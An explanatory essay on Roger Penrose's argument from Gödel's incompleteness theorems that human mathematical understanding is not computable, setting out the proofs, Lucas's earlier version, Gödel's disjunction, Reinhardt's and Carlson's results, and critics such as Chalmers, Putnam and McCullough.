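# Roger Penrose's Gödelian Argument That Mathematical Understanding Is Not Computable

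## The basic argument and the theorem behind it

Roger Penrose, an English mathematical physicist, has argued for decades that human mathematical understanding cannot consist of running a computer program. He made the case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and, at much greater length, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both versions rest on the incompleteness theorems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If Penrose is right, no computer could establish everything that mathematicians can, however fast it ran and however good its program. He also inferred that the physics of the brain must contain something no computer can simulate, but this inference is not part of the argument itself. According to *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019), most philosophers and logicians remain unconvinced by the argument, though they agree much less about what is wrong with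 it.

In a reply to nine critics of *Shadows*, Penrose (1996) recalled that he came to his view in 1952/53, when he was a new graduate student in algebraic geometry at Cambridge and sat in on a logic course by a lecturer named Steen. Until then he had leaned towards what people now call strong AI, the view that the mind is a kind of computer. He also had a vague notion of Gödel's theorem, which bothered him because it seemed to put some mathematical truths permanently beyond human reason. Steen's lectures persuaded him of nearly the opposite. If mathematicians can trust any given fixed set of rules for proving things, Gödel's method gives them a further truth that the rules miss, and they can trust that too. Penrose concluded that human reasoning cannot consist in following any such set of rules. The argument depends heavily on this trust, and most of the later dispute is about it.

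### Computations that never stop

An algorithm is a procedure so exact that a machine could carry it out without judgement. The standard formal definition uses the Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer with unlimited time and memory.

Some computations stop and others run forever. Stapp (1994), in *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?*, gives an example. One search goes through 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, looking for a number that is not the sum of three squares (0 counts as a square). It passes 5, which is 4+1+0, and 6, which is 4+1+1, then stops at 7, the first number that is not such a sum. If the search allows four squares instead, it passes 7, which is 4+1+1+1, and never stops, because every whole number is a sum of four squares, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved in 1770.

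If a computation stops, running it for long enough will show that it does, but showing that a computation never stops requires a proof, such as Lagrange's. Penrose uses the term "P-sentence" for a statement that a specified computation never stops (logicians say "Π1-sentence"). Most of his reasoning needs only statements of this kind.

A formal system, F, consists of axioms and rules so exact that a computer could list every theorem they yield. One example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. F is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which is in general a stronger condition. For P-sentences, though, the two conditions are equivalent, an observation that Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, credits to David Hilbert. Suppose that a consistent F that includes ordinary arithmetic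 proves that some computation never stops, but the computation does stop. Then F also proves that it stops, since the whole finite run can be written out as a proof, and this makes F inconsistent, contrary to the assumption. So if such an F proves that a computation never stops, the computation does run forever.

Penrose wants to refute mechanism, the thesis that some Turing machine could produce exactly the mathematical truths that an idealised human mathematician can establish. The idealised mathematician makes no mistakes and has unlimited time and paper. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, considers only this mathematical output and leaves aside whether a machine could be creative or fall in love.

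### The proof in *Shadows of the Mind*

The theorem itself is short, and Feferman, who found plenty to complain about elsewhere in the book, had no quarrel with it.

Programs are finite strings of symbols, so one can list all the computations that act on a single whole number as C_0, C_1, C_2 and so on, where C_q(n) is computation number q applied to n. One of them is the search for sums of squares, with n as the number of squares. Suppose that mathematicians have some procedure A for establishing that computations never stop. They give it q and n, and if it stops, they conclude that C_q(n) runs for ever. A may miss many cases. It only has to be sound, meaning that if A(q,n) stops, then C_q(n) never stops.

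1. Give A the same number twice. A(n,n) is then a computation on the single number n, so it is somewhere on the list. Say it is number k. Then A(n,n) is the same computation as C_k(n), for every n.
2. Let n be k. Now A(k,k) and C_k(k) are one and the same computation.
3. Suppose this computation stops. Then A(k,k) has stopped, and since A is sound, C_k(k) never stops. That is a contradiction, so the computation does not stop.
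4. C_k(k) therefore runs for ever, and A, which would have to stop in order to signal this, runs for ever too.

Anyone who follows these steps and knows that A is sound therefore knows something that A will never establish. The steps are a variant of the diagonal argument that Turing used in 1937 to show that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a computation stops. Finding k takes no insight, because a computer can calculate it from the program for A.

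Stapp questioned the argument's starting assumption that there is a single A. He thought each non-stopping computation that people can recognise might need its own line of thought, and that a fixed rule leading from every solvable problem to its solution would be more astonishing than anything Penrose hoped to derive from it. But the rule can be simple. If mechanism is true, one machine eventually lists every P-sentence that mathematicians can establish, and A can search this list and stop if it finds "C_q(n) never stops". Feferman remarks that it would be ridiculous to imagine mathematicians working this way, but the proof needs only that such an A exists. Stapp's other objection, that people do not know the rules of their own brains as they know the rules of arithmetic, is much harder to answer, and it is a form of the objection that the algorithm may be unknowable.

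### Gödel's two theorems

When A is a search through the theorems of a formal system F, the proof shows that if F is consistent, some true P-sentence is not among F's theorems. This is in substance Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which holds for every consistent F that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Gödel's own example was a sentence equivalent to the statement that the sentence itself has no proof in F.

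His second theorem gives another example, the statement that F is consistent. If F is consistent, F does not prove this statement. The statement is a P-sentence because it amounts to the claim that a search through all the proofs in F for a proof of 0=1 never stops. PA proves that the two examples are equivalent. Penrose uses the statement of consistency as his Gödel sentence, G(F).

The first two printings of *Shadows* relied on omega-consistency, which is stronger than consistency. A system is omega-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while refuting the property for 0, 1, 2 and so on, one by one. Penrose mistook the statement of omega-consistency for a P-sentence. Feferman listed this among several technical errors, but judged that they did not by themselves undermine Penrose's case. Penrose accepted the corrections and replaced the statement with G(F).

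Penrose also wrote, mistakenly, that if F is consistent, then F with G(F) added is consistent too. A counterexample is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". By the second theorem, PA cannot refute this false axiom, so the new system is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. But adding that Gödel sentence produces a contradiction, because it implies that the new system is consistent, and hence that PA, which the system includes, is consistent too. As Cheng points out, the popular picture of a mathematician adding one Gödel sentence after another for ever needs a stronger assumption than the consistency of the starting system.

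### Conclusion G, and the word "knowably"

Penrose concludes from the theorem he labels G that mathematicians do not find out what is true by running a "knowably sound algorithm". An algorithm is knowably sound if mathematicians could come to know, with mathematical certainty, that it is sound. Penrose's word for this standard is "unassailable", meaning that mathematicians regard the conclusion as fully established rather than as a good guess.

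The proof of G is by contradiction. Suppose that F captures everything mathematicians can establish, and that they can know F to be sound. Then they can know that F is consistent, which amounts to knowing G(F). But F does not prove G(F), so F does not capture everything they can establish. G is hard to dispute, and Penrose noted with some satisfaction that none of his nine critics had done so. Without the word "knowably", however, G would be a flat denial of mechanism, which the proof does not establish.

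F can itself prove the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)". Penrose takes G(F) to be the statement that F is consistent, so the conditional is trivial. If G(F) is instead Gödel's self-referring sentence, the conditional is harder to prove, but PA can still prove it. So following Gödel's reasoning gives a human no advantage over the machine. Any human advantage lies in knowing that F is consistent, which would allow the human to conclude G(F).

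The claim to know this is plausible for familiar systems. People trust PA because they understand what its axioms are about and can see that they are true of the whole numbers. Feferman adds that there are other routes, since proof theorists have often shown that one system is consistent provided that another, which is easier to believe in, is consistent. But mechanism is only the thesis that some F matches the idealised mathematician. This F may look nothing like PA.

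Koellner shows that adding a single axiom to PA can produce a system that nobody knows to be consistent. The example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Georg Kreisel had shown that the hypothesis can be written as a P-sentence, so PA with the hypothesis added is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether it was. The same construction works for any open P-sentence. Someone who could tell, for every F, whether it is consistent could also tell, for every P-sentence, whether it is true, and no Turing machine can do that. An argument against mechanism that starts by crediting mathematicians with this power therefore assumes its conclusion.

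### Lucas in 1961, Penrose in 1989

Before Penrose, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem proves mechanism false. He reasoned that a machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. So for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that the machine cannot produce as true but that a human being can see is true.

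The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* describes Lucas's argument as something like a running contest rather than a single proof against all machines. The mechanist specifies a machine, and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence to the machine, Lucas replies that the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had pointed out the flaw to Lucas before Lucas's paper came out. Lucas needs to know that the machine is consistent, and if he is himself a machine, Gödel's second theorem suggests that he cannot establish his own consistency.

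A result that Cheng takes from Stanisław Krajewski illustrates the problem. Suppose Lucas answers by following a computable rule that assigns to every consistent machine a sentence that machine does not produce. Then his answers contradict one another. If they were consistent, some consistent machine would produce exactly those answers. The rule would assign that machine a sentence it does not produce, but the machine would produce that sentence because it is one of Lucas's answers. Lucas can escape this contradiction only if he can sort consistent machines from inconsistent ones in a way that no program could, and whether he can do this is the point in dispute.

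Unlike Lucas, Penrose worked with Turing's theorem in *The Emperor's New Mind*. Lucas (2003), looking back at his original paper in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, concedes that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies more directly to machines. Penrose also asked about the algorithm that mathematicians as a community would be using when they decide what is true, rather than a machine that somebody puts forward as a model of a mind, which was Lucas's target.

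Penrose also tried to answer the objection that the algorithm behind mathematical understanding might be too complicated for anyone to check. He argued that mathematicians do not "bow down to the authority of some obscure rules". A proof convinces them because they can reduce each step to something simple and obvious. He concluded that any such algorithm would have to be open to inspection. Mathematicians would then see that it was sound, and could use Gödel's theorem to find a truth that it could not establish.

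In 1990 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* ran a set of commentaries on the book. In one of them, *An undefended flank*, the Cambridge philosopher Jeremy Butterfield called this step a non sequitur, because the program could be too complex for anyone to survey and mathematics could still keep its rigorous standards of proof. This seems right. The demand for simple and obvious steps applies to the proofs that mathematicians write down. The program, if there is one, is whatever goes on in their heads when a step strikes them as obvious, and it could run to billions of instructions without making any line of a proof obscure. People similarly recognise a face at a glance without knowing how they do it. To get from clear proofs to a clear algorithm, Penrose needs something more, which he identified in 1996 as mathematicians' belief that they are "really doing what they think they are doing".

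In the same issue, Davis observed in *Is mathematical insight algorithmic?* that mathematicians' agreement about proofs is no mystery, since a mechanical check can settle whether a conclusion follows from given axioms. Chalmers, in *Computing the thinkable*, suggested that people "see" the truth of Gödel sentences because they have a built-in faith that their systems are consistent, and that one could build the same faith into a machine. This suggestion does not fully answer Penrose, because a machine with the added faith is a new formal system with its own Gödel sentence. But it does count against a stronger claim in the 1989 book, that merely seeing such a sentence to be true reveals something non-algorithmic at work.

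### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel considered the same question in a 1951 lecture but drew a much weaker conclusion than Lucas and Penrose later did. In Koellner's account of his reasoning, F is what a given formal system proves, T is the set of true statements, and K is what is absolutely provable, meaning provable by any means available to the idealised human mind rather than within one particular system. The incompleteness theorems show that F never includes all of T if the system is sound, but by themselves they don't establish anything about K.

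Gödel's next step uses K, but only conditionally. Nobody can perceive with mathematical certainty that all the axioms and rules of F are correct and also maintain that F contains all of mathematics. Anyone who perceives that they are correct also perceives that they are consistent, which F does not prove. Gödel thus reached Penrose's conclusion G more than forty years before Penrose did.

The remaining possibility is that some F yields exactly K, although no human being could ever know for certain that everything it yields is correct. The mind would then be, in Gödel's words, a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning". In that case G(F) would be true, because K contains only truths and F is therefore consistent. But F would not prove G(F), so G(F) would not be in K, and neither would its negation, which is false. No human mind could then settle G(F) by any proof. Gödel's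 disjunction is therefore that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine in mathematics, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Both could be true. The unsolvable problems, if there are any, would include fairly elementary ones about whole-number solutions of equations.

Gödel was convinced of the first half and thought the second was false, believing that human reason can answer every mathematical question it can pose. But he claimed only the disjunction as a "mathematically established fact" and did not think he could prove either point. He thought a proof that the mind is not a machine would have to wait until somebody resolved the paradoxes that arise when concepts like truth apply to themselves.

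Some think that even this claimed too much. *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions* (2020) objects that a theorem of pure mathematics cannot by itself settle whether the mind is a machine, since that question is surely not purely mathematical. George Boolos, in an introduction to the lecture that Feferman quotes with approval, complained that it is far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a Turing machine. Both have a point about the wording, but the reasoning is valid if we assume an idealised mathematician who proves only truths and whose output can be compared with a machine's. A critic who rejects that assumption can object to the disjunction, but has an even stronger objection to Penrose's argument, which needs the same idealisation and requires more of it.

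Penrose wants to establish the first half outright. The theorem gives him G, which rules out every F except one that captures all of human mathematics and that no human could know to be sound. In 1996 he accepted that such an F was logically possible, but asked whether anyone could seriously find it plausible.

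## Whether the algorithm could be beyond our knowledge

In most of chapter 3 of *Shadows*, Penrose tries to rule out the F that conclusion G leaves possible. He supposes for the sake of argument that some algorithm underlies mathematical understanding, and distinguishes three cases by how much people could know about it.

- People could know the algorithm, and could also know that it underlies their understanding.
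- People could know the algorithm, but could not know that it has this role or that it is sound.
- People could not know the algorithm at all. Putnam (1995), in a review also titled *Shadows of the mind*, quotes Penrose's definition: an algorithm "whose very specification is beyond what can be achieved in practice".

Penrose deals quickly with the case where people know both the algorithm and its role. In a passage quoted by the computer scientist McDermott (1995) in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, he argues that a mathematician who believes F underlies their understanding must also believe F is sound, because it would be unreasonable to disbelieve the basis of one's own unassailable beliefs. The proof of G then applies, so F cannot be the whole of their understanding.

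McDermott rejected even this. If somebody showed him a program listing and claimed that it embodied him, he would have no reason to think its conclusions were always correct. His objection depends on human error, which needs separate treatment. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, grants Penrose that people are fundamentally sound and still sees no threat to AI. If we know that we are sound and that F captures our reasoning, then we know that F is sound. But Chalmers sees no reason to think we could know that F captures our reasoning. Introspection would not tell us. Brain science might, but that knowledge would rest partly on observation, whereas F covers only what people can establish by reasoning, so learning from a brain scanner that F is consistent involves no contradiction. Penrose's new argument is meant to exclude even such a discovery.

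### The theorem-proving machine

A harder case to exclude is an algorithm that people could have in front of them without being able to tell that it is sound. Gödel imagined something like this, which Penrose calls Gödel's "theorem-proving machine", or T. In Penrose's version, T lists exactly those true P-sentences that human mathematicians can in principle perceive to be true. Someone might discover T empirically and watch it get one answer after another right, but no human could ever prove that it would continue to do so.

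In a passage that Koellner quotes, Gödel noted that if the mind were such a machine, its inability to understand itself would wrongly appear to it as "boundlessness or inexhaustibility". So even if mechanism were true, we would expect to feel that we can always go a step beyond any given system, the same feeling that had so impressed the young Penrose in Steen's lectures.

In section 3.3 of *Shadows*, Penrose tries to show that T is absurd by arguing that mathematicians could check its axioms and rules of procedure one by one. They could see that each axiom was true, since T lists only what they can establish. They could also see that each rule was valid. A rule that nobody could justify, but that always led to results people could justify, would have to work "somewhat miraculously". If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, then T is sound and mathematicians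 can know it.

This argument does not justify the step from "each" to "all". If T has infinitely many axioms, being able to establish each one does not guarantee being able to establish that they are all true. For example, for each finite set of its own axioms, PA proves that the set is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem it does not prove that all its axioms together are consistent.

Chalmers objects to picturing T as a system of axioms and rules. Mechanism allows any kind of program, including a simulation of a whole human brain that takes a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". Nobody could break such a program down into axioms and rules of inference. For any machine that accepts a class of statements, one can construct an equivalent system of axioms and rules, a result Chalmers credits to the logician William Craig, but the rules of this system may be about as complicated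 as the original program. Putnam points out that a legitimate formal system can have the single rule "run this program, and write down whatever sentence it outputs as a theorem", followed by enough code to fill a telephone book. It would not be surprising if nobody could see that this rule is valid.

Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, describes what the program might be. It simulates every particle in Penrose's brain according to quantum mechanics. A second program converts the question of whether some Turing machine halts into stimulation of the simulated auditory nerve, and a third monitors the signals to the vocal cords for words to the effect that Penrose is unassailably convinced that the machine does not halt. If they appear, the computer prints "does not halt". This device produces verdicts on P-sentences, so Gödel's theorem can be applied to it. But in place of axioms,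 it has a description of the initial state of a brain, and its rules specify how that state changes over time. Section 3.3 gives no method for checking whether rules of this kind lead to true mathematics.

Even ordinary-looking rules could fail Penrose's test. Suppose a mathematician starts with PA, adds its Gödel sentence, adds the Gödel sentence of the result, and so on. *Can Humans Escape Gödel?* (McCullough 1995) describes how the mathematician may then notice that this process could be automated, and merge all these systems into one "Omega theory". The Omega theory has a Gödel sentence too, so the process starts again, leading to a second Omega theory and eventually to theories built out of infinitely many Omega theories. To trust each new stage, the mathematician must grasp the rule that organises all the earlier ones, and these rules get more and more complicated. Chalmers suggests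 that recognising T's rule as valid might be like taking the step that is too complex for us. People could then reason soundly in accordance with the rule without ever being able to see that it was sound.

### The program Penrose overlooked

Putnam's main complaint is that Penrose left a gap between his cases. Penrose limits the algorithms that people could know to rules "simple enough to appreciate in a perfectly conscious way", and by an unknowable algorithm he means one that people could not even write down. A program of a million lines fits neither description, because people could print it out and still be unable to tell whether it would output only correct proofs. Putnam adds that such a program might generate all and only the rules that mathematicians rely on or could be persuaded to rely on. Mathematicians could then know that each rule is sound without knowing that the program generates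 exactly these rules.

Penrose answered the review in a letter to the *New York Times*, which had first published it. According to Putnam, Penrose tacitly admitted that his discussion of knowable algorithms did not cover this program. Putnam says Penrose classed it as unknowable instead, forgetting that he had restricted that category to programs too complex to write down.

Penrose has a better reply, which is that his mathematician is idealised and has unlimited time, so he could read a telephone book of code or a billion of them. Maudlin considers a similar case, a Penrose with a brain big enough to take in the program that simulates him. He points out that simulating the bigger brain would need a different program, whose soundness the bigger brain could not prove. A more direct answer is that unlimited reading time does not enable someone to recognise soundness. PA with one open P-sentence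 added is a very short system, but reading it does not show whether it is sound.

In 1996 Penrose said he had only meant to show that T was "a very far-fetched possibility indeed", and had not called it entirely illogical. He had been thinking of the sort of algorithm a logician might take seriously. He saw no reason to expect that a T that came out of some learning process and looked nothing like a formal system would exist, unless one was already committed to the computational view. He conceded that T's existence "does not seem at all out of the question" if one describes it as the existence of whole-number equations that no human mind could ever settle.

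That falls well short of the "very clear-cut argument" that Penrose promises in *Shadows*. He may well be right that T is an odd thing to believe in, but a mechanist needs only a possibility that the proof has not excluded, and Penrose agrees that there is one.

### Could evolution have produced it?

If nobody could know the algorithm, nobody could examine its rules to see whether they look sound. Penrose instead asks how such an algorithm could have arisen, and considers natural selection and deliberate construction by engineers.

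T would have to deal correctly with mathematics far beyond the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms for set theory (ZF), which are strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. Mathematicians who trust ZF can apply Gödel's method to it and reach P-sentences that ZF does not prove. Such mathematics did not matter to our remote ancestors, so natural selection could not have favoured an algorithm for getting it right. Penrose thinks selection favoured a general quality of understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. This quality was useful for many things and happened to extend to set theory.

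A general ability could plausibly extend from hunting and toolmaking to set theory, but that doesn't show that the ability is not computational. A creature that had evolved to learn rules, check them against cases and rely on the ones that held up could learn to trust ZF without a special gene for it. It could come to accept that ZF is consistent in the same way. Penrose's answer is that understanding seems to be a simple, common-sense quality, and that if it were both simple and computational, people could know the algorithm and the basic Gödel argument would apply to it. But an ability that seems simple to its owner may still depend on very complicated machinery.

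### Robots that learn mathematics

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that human thinking uses "bottom-up" algorithms. In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, Penrose (1996) takes this objection more seriously than most. A top-down algorithm is a definite procedure already known to solve a particular problem. A bottom-up algorithm is more loosely organised and gradually improves as it learns from experience. People might be unable to say what rules it ended up with.

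To address the possibility that the algorithm is beyond our knowledge, Penrose imagines engineers who build robots and let them learn mathematics. They can use artificial neural networks, genetic algorithms, random inputs, simulated surroundings and even natural selection among the robots. Penrose accepts that the result may be "of almost unimaginable complication", but he argues that the methods that produced it would not be mysterious. If they were, he remarks, there would be no point in people trying to do AI.

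The robots make mistakes and guesses, as people do, so Penrose has each robot mark with a star the conclusions it holds to be unassailable by its own standards. For the main argument he considers only starred P-sentences. Even with randomness, the robots' inputs and surroundings can be supplied as digital data, with only finitely many possibilities, so one enormous computation could in principle simulate all the robots that might result and collect everything they star.

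Let M be the complete specification of the methods of construction. From M we can define a formal system, Q(M), that yields the starred P-sentences and their logical consequences. Nobody has to understand any robot's wiring to specify Q(M), because "build the robots this way and list what they star" is already a specification. Penrose concludes that if people can know how to make mathematical robots, they can also know the system that captures the robots' mathematics.

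But the G argument needs a system that is knowably sound, and knowing M only lets people identify which system they have. Q(M) is another case of Putnam's single rule, with a training method in place of the telephone book. To know that Q(M) is sound, the engineers would have to prove that their method leads to robots that star only truths, whatever the random inputs. Testing the robots for centuries might give them excellent evidence for this, but it would not make the conclusion unassailable.

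McDermott doubts that such a proof would ever be possible. Human mathematicians depend on colleagues, and some took up the subject because of a beloved third-grade teacher, so a faithful simulation would have to include the colleagues and the teacher. He thinks it would grow into billions of copies of the universe, run in the hope that many contained mathematicians interested in the problem. He is willing to grant all this in principle, but not that we would believe the whole ensemble to be a sound method of inference, since most of the computation is physics and it isn't even clear how to find the mathematicians in it.

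Penrose also lets the robots reason about Q(M) themselves. Because they trust their own starred assertions, they may be able to reach a conclusion about Q(M) that their makers cannot. His new argument depends on that possibility.

Penrose objects that if the algorithm were unknowable, engineers could never build human-level intelligence in practice. Putnam replies that this may be so, but mechanism is a thesis about what some Turing machine could do in principle, so the failure of every engineering project would not refute it.

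### Being a machine and knowing which one

In the 1980s, the logician William Reinhardt drew a distinction that clarifies much of this dispute. "I am some machine", "I know that I am some machine" and "I know which machine I am" are different claims, and a mechanist is committed only to the first.

Reinhardt studied them in formal settings where one can prove what follows from what. Koellner uses a system called EAT, which is PA with added axioms for truth and for K, what the idealised mathematician can establish. The axioms for K are very generous. They say that the idealised mathematician knows every law of logic, knows whatever follows from what they know, knows only truths, and knows that they know each thing they know. The mathematician also knows these axioms, and so knows, of any given sentence, that if it is in K, it is true. Penrose's opponents often refuse to grant this much.

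Number the formal systems F_0, F_1, F_2 and so on, and let e stand for one of these numbers.

| Claim | In symbols | Added to EAT |
|---|---|---|
| I am some machine | ∃e (K = F_e) | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| I know that I am some machine | K ∃e (K = F_e) | Consistent (Carlson) |
| I know which machine I am | ∃e K (K = F_e) | Inconsistent (Reinhardt) |

Suppose the idealised mathematician knows that some particular F_e proves exactly the statements in K. The mathematician also knows that 0=1 is not in K, because it is false, and therefore knows that F_e does not prove 0=1. This amounts to knowing G(F_e), and the contradiction follows as in the proof of G.

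That is Penrose's argument against an algorithm whose role people could know, and in EAT it is a valid proof. It does not extend to the other two claims. Reinhardt proved that EAT is consistent with the idealised mathematician being a machine. He conjectured that it is also consistent with the mathematician knowing this, and Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000. The claim Carlson showed to be consistent differs from the one Penrose's argument rules out only in the order of K and ∃e. Similarly, someone can know that one of the tickets in a lottery will win without knowing which one.

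These results show that no argument using only the assumptions of EAT can prove that people are not machines, though they do not show that anybody is one. Koellner finds it hard to see what further assumption Lucas or Penrose was relying on in the earlier arguments. McCullough describes the remaining choice informally, saying that if human reasoning is computable, then either it is unsound or people cannot know both what their reasoning powers are and that those powers are sound.

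An argument from stronger assumptions could still succeed. EAT's notion of truth does not apply to sentences that mention truth, and Penrose's new argument needs one that does. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner therefore uses a stronger system with such a notion, and proves that this system can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's disjunction.

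## The new argument: supposing that one is a given formal system

Most of the objections so far rely on the point that people shown the program behind their own mathematics might be unable to tell that it was sound. Late in chapter 3 of *Shadows*, Penrose gives an argument meant to work even if they can't. He called it the central new argument of the book, and he was puzzled that Chalmers was the only one of his nine critics to discuss it.

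### The argument in steps

Penrose (1996) restated the argument in a single paragraph. "I am F" is his shorthand for "F captures all the methods of mathematical proof open to humans in principle". F′ is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. An idealised mathematician who is presented with some F reasons as follows.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Then F is sound, because human methods of proof are sound.
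3. F′ is sound too, because its extra axiom is true on this supposition.
4. So F′ is consistent. Its Gödel sentence G(F′), which asserts exactly this, is therefore true, and by Gödel's second theorem F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now established that if I am F, then G(F′) is true. If I am F, then F captures this piece of reasoning like any other, so F proves "if I am F, then G(F′)".
6. F′ contains everything in F and also has the axiom "I am F". So F′ proves G(F′), which contradicts step 4.
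7. Therefore I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system in place of F.

The mathematician does not have to examine F, because its soundness follows from the supposition that the mathematician is F, together with the mathematician's trust in human proof. The steps would be the same if F were Putnam's telephone book of code or Maudlin's simulated brain.

F′ is essential to the argument. Without it, the mathematician could conclude only "if I am F, then G(F)". F could prove this conditional without contradiction, since F does not have "I am F" as an axiom and so cannot go on to prove G(F).

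Chalmers took the argument to assume that I know that I am F. On that reading, it shows only that nobody could find out which system they are, for example by studying the brain. Penrose replied that he needs only the supposition that I am F. He is right about the form of the argument, because step 5 requires me to know a conditional, not that its antecedent is true. So if the argument works, it shows that I am not a machine at all, rather than only that I cannot know which machine I am.

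### The robot that went mad

In section 3.16 of *Shadows*, the reasoners are the robots built according to M, with their starred P-sentences. The counterpart of F′ is Q_M(M), the system of P-sentences that the robots hold to follow unassailably from the supposition that they were built according to M.

Section 3.23 presents this argument as a dialogue between an AI engineer, Albert Imperator, and his robot MJC. MJC's mathematical understanding is only slightly ahead of humanity's, but it is extremely good at computation and can easily take in the whole of M. Because MJC trusts the assertions it has starred, supposing that M produced it leads it to accept the Gödel sentence of Q_M(M). No robot built according to M should be able to reach that sentence from that supposition, so MJC concludes that M cannot account for it. The only explanation it can find is that God implanted a Divine Algorithm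 through the chance elements in its construction, and it goes mad.

Some critics found the robot's character implausible. Penrose answered that he did not believe in such a robot either, since the dialogue is a reductio ad absurdum. It assumes that AI can produce a robot mathematician and derives absurd consequences from that assumption.

### A contradiction without the machine

Chalmers thought this argument much better than Penrose's earlier ones and free of their obvious flaws, though it seemed to reach its conclusion "as if by magic". He came to think the problem was the trust behind step 2. At McCullough's suggestion, he adapted a result by the logician Martin Löb to show that this trust leads to a contradiction even without the supposition "I am F".

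B(A) stands for "I believe A", where belief means unassailable belief. Chalmers considers a reasoner who can do ordinary arithmetic and satisfies three conditions.

- If the reasoner can assert A, it can assert B(A).
- The reasoner asserts that it can draw simple inferences: if B(A) and B(A → C), then B(C).
- The reasoner asserts that if B(A), then B(B(A)).

Suppose the reasoner also asserts its own consistency, in the form "not B(0=1)". Gödel's diagonal method supplies a sentence G that the reasoner can prove equivalent to "not B(G)". In effect, G means "I do not believe G". Slightly shortened, the derivation is this:

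1. If B(G), then B(B(G)). But the reasoner also believes that G implies "not B(G)", so if B(G), then B(not B(G)) as well. It would then believe a contradiction, and hence B(0=1).
2. The reasoner asserts "not B(0=1)", so it can assert "not B(G)".
3. This is equivalent to G, so it can assert G.
4. It can therefore assert B(G), which contradicts what it asserted in step 2.

The derivation does not require the reasoner to be a computer. McCullough gives the example of a theory that no computer could list, which consists of the usual axioms of set theory together with every true statement of arithmetic. Gödel's method still applies because the language of set theory can define which statements are theorems of this theory. The theory therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

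He also describes an experiment in which probes in a subject's brain detect beliefs directly and light a "yes" or "no" lamp according to the subject's answer to each question. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' lamp light?" If the subject believes it won't, the lamp lights and the belief is false. A subject who is certain of never being wrong can work out that the lamp won't light, but reaching that conclusion lights it, however carefully the subject reasons.

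Penrose objected to McCullough's use of the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose". He considered it a travesty of his argument and too much like the paradoxical "This sentence is false". But McCullough had already pointed out that one can construct G without explicit self-reference, and the derivation above does so.

If Chalmers is right, the contradiction in step 6 of Penrose's argument gives us no reason to reject "I am F" rather than the claim that we know, unassailably, that we are sound. McCullough adds that Penrose can hardly keep this claim and reject only the idea that the mind is computable. Penrose expects a future science to explain the brain, presumably with mathematics. A mathematical theory of the brain, computable or not, would let us define which statements an idealised human finds unassailable, and then construct G for humans. So the same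 reasoning would rule out every mathematical theory of the mind, including the kind Penrose hopes for.

This is compatible with the consistency of EAT, whose idealised mathematician also trusts K. As Stern explains in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, the grammar of such systems doesn't allow paradoxical sentences like G. Penrose's new argument needs a richer language because it puts "I am F", a statement about K, inside the system that is supposed to match K.

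### Penrose's reply: assert only P-sentences

Penrose found it strange that a mathematician should be unable to trust mathematical proof, since a proof is meant to produce belief. He thought that trusting one's own reasoning is harmless as long as one limits the kind of statement this trust covers.

Penrose gives an example of an imaginary reasoner with access to an oracle, Turing's name for a device that answers questions no program can answer. This reasoner pronounces only on P-sentences, and always correctly. In its "internal musings" it may think about anything, including the fact that all its pronouncements are correct. The diagonal method produces a sentence that would pose a problem for the reasoner, but that sentence is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to pronounce on it. Penrose says the same approach works for some more complicated classes of sentence, provided there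 is always some limit. He compares this to set theory, where one can reason about sets of sets but not about the set of all sets.

The example shows that a reasoner can trust itself without contradiction. But the oracle reasoner does not use its self-trust in a proof, as the new argument requires. "I am F" is a statement about what humans can establish, so it is not a P-sentence. Neither is the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)", although G(F′) by itself is one. If F yields only P-sentences, it does not yield this conditional, and step 5 fails.

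Stern finds that steps 3 and 5 fail if the argument's principles are restricted to arithmetic, which allows far more than P-sentences. F′ proves a statement A exactly when F proves "if I am F, then A". Trusting F′ therefore requires trusting F about conditionals of this form. These are not arithmetical statements, so trusting F about arithmetic is not enough, and step 3 does not follow from step 2. Step 5 fails because the principle that whatever I prove is among the things I can establish no longer covers the conditional.

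Penrose maintained that section 3.16 respects the limit, since the robots put stars only on P-sentences. Q_M(M) does list only P-sentences, but the reasoning that produces the list is not restricted to them. A P-sentence S is listed because the robots hold it unassailable that if they were built according to M, then S. This conditional is again not a P-sentence, and the robots must trust such conditionals to conclude that Q_M(M) is sound.

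Penrose could reply that the robots' trust extends only to these conditionals. This narrower trust need not be paradoxical for a being that no program describes. But it would lead a robot that really was built according to M to conclude, wrongly, that it was not, as happens with MJC. So no sound robot could include this trust in its unassailable reasoning. To apply the argument to people, Penrose has to show that they can have this trust and still be sound. A mechanist will deny that they can and say that people who reason as Penrose does are in MJC's position.

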